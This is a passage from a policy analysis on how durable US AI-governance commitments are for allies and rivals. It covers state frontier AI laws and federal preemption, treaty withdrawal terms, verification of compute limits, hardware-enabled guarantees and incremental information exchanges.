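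A statute is hard to end because many people must agree to repeal it. Suppose each new presidential term has an even chance of bringing in a president hostile to the promise. If that president can revoke it alone, a benefit of b a year promised at the start of a term is worth 5.1b, as in the earlier example. If the hostile president also needs Congress to repeal a law, and Congress would agree one time in four, the promise is worth 8.1b. A hostile president who fails to repeal the law can still enforce it weakly. If every such president halved its yearly value this way, the promise would be worth 7.1b.

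These figures matter to partners only if the law gives them something. A statute could keep CAISI open, but a president could still legally end the joint tests with Britain unless the statute also required CAISI to work with allied testers.

Senator Maria Cantwell's proposals go further toward what allies want. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and so is likely to chair it from January. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, published in October 2026, proposes barring the release of any covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets federal standards. It also calls for American-led cooperation on common standards abroad. But it is a set of principles, not yet a bill, and the audit requirement would conflict with Trump's June order, which ruled out compulsory approval before release.

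Any bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. LawAI, a research group, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, and expected resistance from both parties. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe. A law on disclosure and audits looks possible before 2029, but one that obliges the president to share anything with foreign governments looks much less likely.

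### State laws and federal attempts to override them

Some of what a federal statute would require is already law in three states. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main provisions require developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and bar them from punishing employees who expose wrongdoing (Center Forward, 2026). New York passed its law in late 2025 and Illinois in mid-2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three laws nearly identical, except that Illinois also requires large developers to undergo independent audits.

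A president cannot repeal these state laws, so they protect foreigners both when a new president takes office and when a sitting one changes course. British officials can read a published safety framework as easily as Californian officials can. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so three states may in effect set a national rule.

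The protection is narrow, though. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that California chose disclosure over restrictions on what models can do. The Constitution also forbids states from making treaties, or agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. California can publish information that Japan finds useful, but it can't give Japan a binding promise to keep doing so. Its law also couldn't have kept Fable 5 online when the Commerce Department ordered foreign users cut off.

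The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws since December 2025, when an executive order set up a process for challenging them. The order itself doesn't displace any of these laws, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, so they stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department refers a law to the Justice Department's task force, the department sues, and a judge decides whether to block the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to weaken state AI laws.

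The first such challenge appears to have come in the spring of 2026, when the federal government joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI to overturn Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument does not obviously apply to laws about safety reports, so even a federal victory in Colorado would leave the California, New York and Illinois laws largely untouched.

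Congress is the greater threat to the state frontier AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the idea returned in a bipartisan draft in June 2026. That draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper thought it could cover all three frontier laws, whereas the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) cited two other California laws as examples, one on training data and one on watermarks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the FRONTIER Act would still override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

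A federal law could therefore leave partners worse off if it replaced the state laws and a later president stopped enforcing it. Suppose federal enforcement has a one-in-two chance of lapsing and state enforcement a one-in-five chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both lapse is only one in ten. A federal law that sets a minimum and leaves state laws in place keeps state enforcement as a backup, but companies would still face the uneven rules they complain about.

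### Notice periods and fixed terms

Treaties that limit weapons usually specify how long they last and how a member may leave. The table draws mainly on Finke's survey of treaties.

| Treaty | Term | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, after which it ended for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
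| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months, citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left, but Boris Yeltsin admitted a breach by Moscow |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months, citing extraordinary events | Russia suspended its part in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months, or longer if the departing state is at war | Nobody has left |

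The requirement to cite extraordinary events does little to stop a government that is determined to withdraw, because that government decides whether the events have occurred. But the government must give its reasons publicly, which may deter impulsive withdrawals.

Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement that caps the computing power used in training. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions under which members could safely raise the cap. If members could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A member could leave earlier only because of extraordinary events, and with four months' notice.

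The short notice period is meant to let members respond to a newcomer, and Finke would leave out the right of withdrawal if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. But a member worried that Washington might withdraw wants a long notice period. If it needs seven months to restart its own development and gets four months' notice, it is exposed for three months. Drafters could serve both aims by setting a short period for withdrawals prompted by outside threats and a longer one for all others, though governments would then argue about a withdrawing member's real reason.

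A long notice period does not help if the departing state stops complying at once, as the United States did when it left the Paris climate agreement for the second time.

A fixed term gives only weak protection against reversal. A five-year agreement would last longer than a presidential term, so at least one new term would begin before it expired. But a hostile president in office near the end of the five years could let it lapse by refusing an extension, without having to withdraw. New START was due to lapse on February 5, 2021, 16 days after Joe Biden took office, and survived because Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it with two days to spare. An expiry date in the middle of a presidential term would at least give officials time to prepare.

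### Detecting a breach

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention while remaining a party to it, and the convention had no inspectors who might have found out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if each suspected the other of using all the resources of a state to cheat.

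Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could start at once by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. They might verify the location of later chips by timing their replies to servers in known places, provided nobody could extract the secret key that identifies each chip. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for hidden data centers, because few factories can make the chips, while a developer can spread training over many sites.

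Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. A site with 10,000 chips has to account for 240,000 chip-hours each day. It could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of it in a data center that both governments trusted. Another method is to limit the connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips with fast internal links but slow links to the outside could still run models that answer users' questions, but could not efficiently join a large training run.

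Most of these methods need years of research. An agreement signed soon would have to rely on inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers, and companies would have to let foreign officials into buildings that hold their most valuable secrets.

Verification deters secret breaches because it shortens how long a cheating state can benefit and lets the other side respond sooner. It does not stop a government from leaving an agreement lawfully. Inspections in Iran did not keep the United States in the 2015 nuclear deal.

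A model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* shows why that time matters. In the model, two blocs have agreed to restrain AI development, and either can break the agreement and restart the race. If each values victory at up to 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and the first to break the agreement has at most a 75 percent chance of winning, a perceived risk of catastrophe of about 10 percent can be enough to keep both in the agreement. In a simplified version, the existing balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing. Breaking the agreement then has an expected value of 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, before allowing for catastrophe. A catastrophe risk of just over 11 percent reduces that to 1, the value of the existing balance.

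If slow detection raised the first mover's chance of victory to 90 percent, the risk of catastrophe would have to reach 26 percent to remove the gain from breaking the agreement. If quick detection held that chance to two thirds, there would be nothing to gain even with no risk of catastrophe. But a new president may value victory more than the last one did. If that president valued it twice as much as the existing balance, the risk needed to deter a breach would rise from 11 to 33 percent, however good the inspectors were.

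### Chips that prevent a breach

The same study examines flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips and could slow even a lawful exit. One version only reports, so that a country can prove what its chips have done. The other enforces rules, for instance by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless the model has passed safety checks. Changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from all or most of the members.

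If the chips themselves enforced the rules, a president could renounce the agreement quickly, but American chips would remain restricted. To exceed the agreed limits, the government would have to produce unrestricted chips, and no country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced ones. Allies that supply essential parts, such as the Netherlands and Japan, could delay it further. Unlike a treaty's notice period, the rules would hold the departing state to its limits while the others prepared.

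The study still concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. A state that secretly found a flaw in the hardware could free its own chips while its partners' chips stayed locked, and could veto any change that would release them. If the system only verifies and reports, the victim of a breach can respond at once. The exception is a breach that could bring decisive power within hours, which the study did not find plausible when it was published in April 2025. It also doubts that anyone can write complete rules for a chip to enforce, because harm often depends on how people use the result of a computation.

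Manufacturing is another weak point. If inspectors examined one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one doctored chip if there were 1,000 of them, and a 95 percent chance if there were 3,000. They would almost certainly miss a single doctored chip, which might be all a thief needed to steal a model.

Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. Other estimates run to several years. Even on the shorter estimate, little time would remain before the next president takes office in January 2029, because governments would also have to agree on a design that neither side suspected of containing a back door.

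### Reassuring a rival about American power

China also worries about what a future US president would do with a decisive lead in AI, a concern that neither inspection nor a cap fully addresses. A government that expected the United States to use such a lead to destroy it might attack first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how Washington could credibly promise not to use its lead that way.

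They identify two difficulties. First, a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, a government's aims can change, because new people take office or because the same people want more once they can get it. They call this the type shift problem. Standard models of signaling assume fixed aims, but if aims can change, Beijing may learn little about the next administration from a sincere signal by the current one.

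Some familiar signals fail for another reason. An aggressive government would gladly pay a sunk cost or an installment cost, such as the expense of a joint laboratory, if that kept its rivals quiet until it was strong enough to ignore them. Patell and Guest also doubt that audience costs would make a commitment credible, since American voters might welcome breaking it.

Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it did not control and go on using them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them, and the penalty would fall on whoever was president at the time. But nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and a government with very powerful AI might take the chips back by force or no longer need them.

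The more conventional proposals include closer congressional oversight of secret weapons programs and a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The law would need careful drafting, because one earlier bill covered operations expected to last more than a week, and an attack with AI-enabled weapons might be over sooner. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Nobody can yet guarantee that models will follow such a document, and a rival would struggle to confirm that the United States had no other models that lacked one.

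The paper argues, more hopefully, that rivals may not need complete reassurance. They are unsure whether a decisive lead is possible and whether the United States would abuse one, so several weak measures together might be enough to make war look like the worse risk. Rivals that expect to catch up also need the promise to hold only until they do. If the lead is about seven months, they might catch up within a single presidency, but they could not rely on this if the lead grew quickly.

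### Steps small enough to lose

A partner can also limit what it would lose from a reversal without making one less likely. Thomas Schelling suggested dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side risks much at any step. Suppose Britain and the United States each owed the other the results of 24 safety tests. If Britain delivered all of its results first, a US reversal could leave it with none in return. If they exchanged one result each per month, Britain would risk only one going unreturned, and would keep everything it had already received.

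The same method could help a country that must meet conditions for access to American chips. In the earlier example, meeting Washington's conditions cost 25 units and access was worth 10 a year, so a cutoff after one year left the country 15 units down. If the work were split into five stages, each could cost 5 units and bring a fifth of the access, worth 2 units a year. A country that had completed one stage would be only 3 units down if it were cut off after a year. Washington might reasonably object that a network with four fifths of its Chinese equipment still in place is not secure.

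As that objection suggests, small steps generally work better for sharing information than for restraint. Governments can exchange test results, incident reports and methods one at a time, and some already do. They cannot so easily divide a decision to forgo a dangerous training run into steps, because a developer that has completed half the run may already have most of what it wanted. A series of small steps also needs to be open-ended, because each side has less reason to be honest in an exchange that both know will be the last.

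### Whether firm promises are too rigid for AI

An agreement that is hard to leave may bind governments to the wrong rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that critics in the debate over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, said a fixed computing threshold would come to catch routine models and miss smaller ones that better training methods had made dangerous. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a cap of 10^26 operations will allow models as capable as those that once needed 8 × 10^26.

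AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that some researchers think treaties are infeasible for now and prefer voluntary codes and standards. Finke adds that too firm an agreement might fail because governments will change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and a government that cannot leave lawfully is more likely to cheat.

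One reply is that a treaty can fix the procedure for setting compute thresholds and leave the thresholds themselves open. Scholefield and colleagues cite framework conventions, in which states first accept general duties and add detailed protocols later, as they did on climate change. Those proposing AI treaties would set thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, but they generally accept that members would have to revise them. One proposal would have members meet at least once a year to do so, and two researchers on thresholds suggest a review as often as every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of government safety institutes could pause the development of a model above the threshold if its risks were unacceptable.

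If a treaty's terms can be revised, a later government could use revision to reverse them unless the treaty controls who can make changes. Biden's executive order let the secretary of commerce change its reporting threshold, so a later secretary could have raised it until no company had to report. But if every member of a treaty must consent to changes, one government can block an urgent one. A treaty could let a majority tighten a limit but require everyone's consent to loosen it. This would protect partners from a president who wanted weaker rules, but a government that found the limit too strict might leave the treaty.

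Governments can safely make a duty hard to escape if it will need little revision. Obligations to give notice, admit inspectors or report serious incidents keep their meaning as models improve, but a numerical threshold for dangerous models cannot stay fixed for long. Even the duty to admit inspectors depends partly on technology, because inspectors who know how to watch a few large data centers will see less if developers learn to train frontier models across hundreds of small ones.
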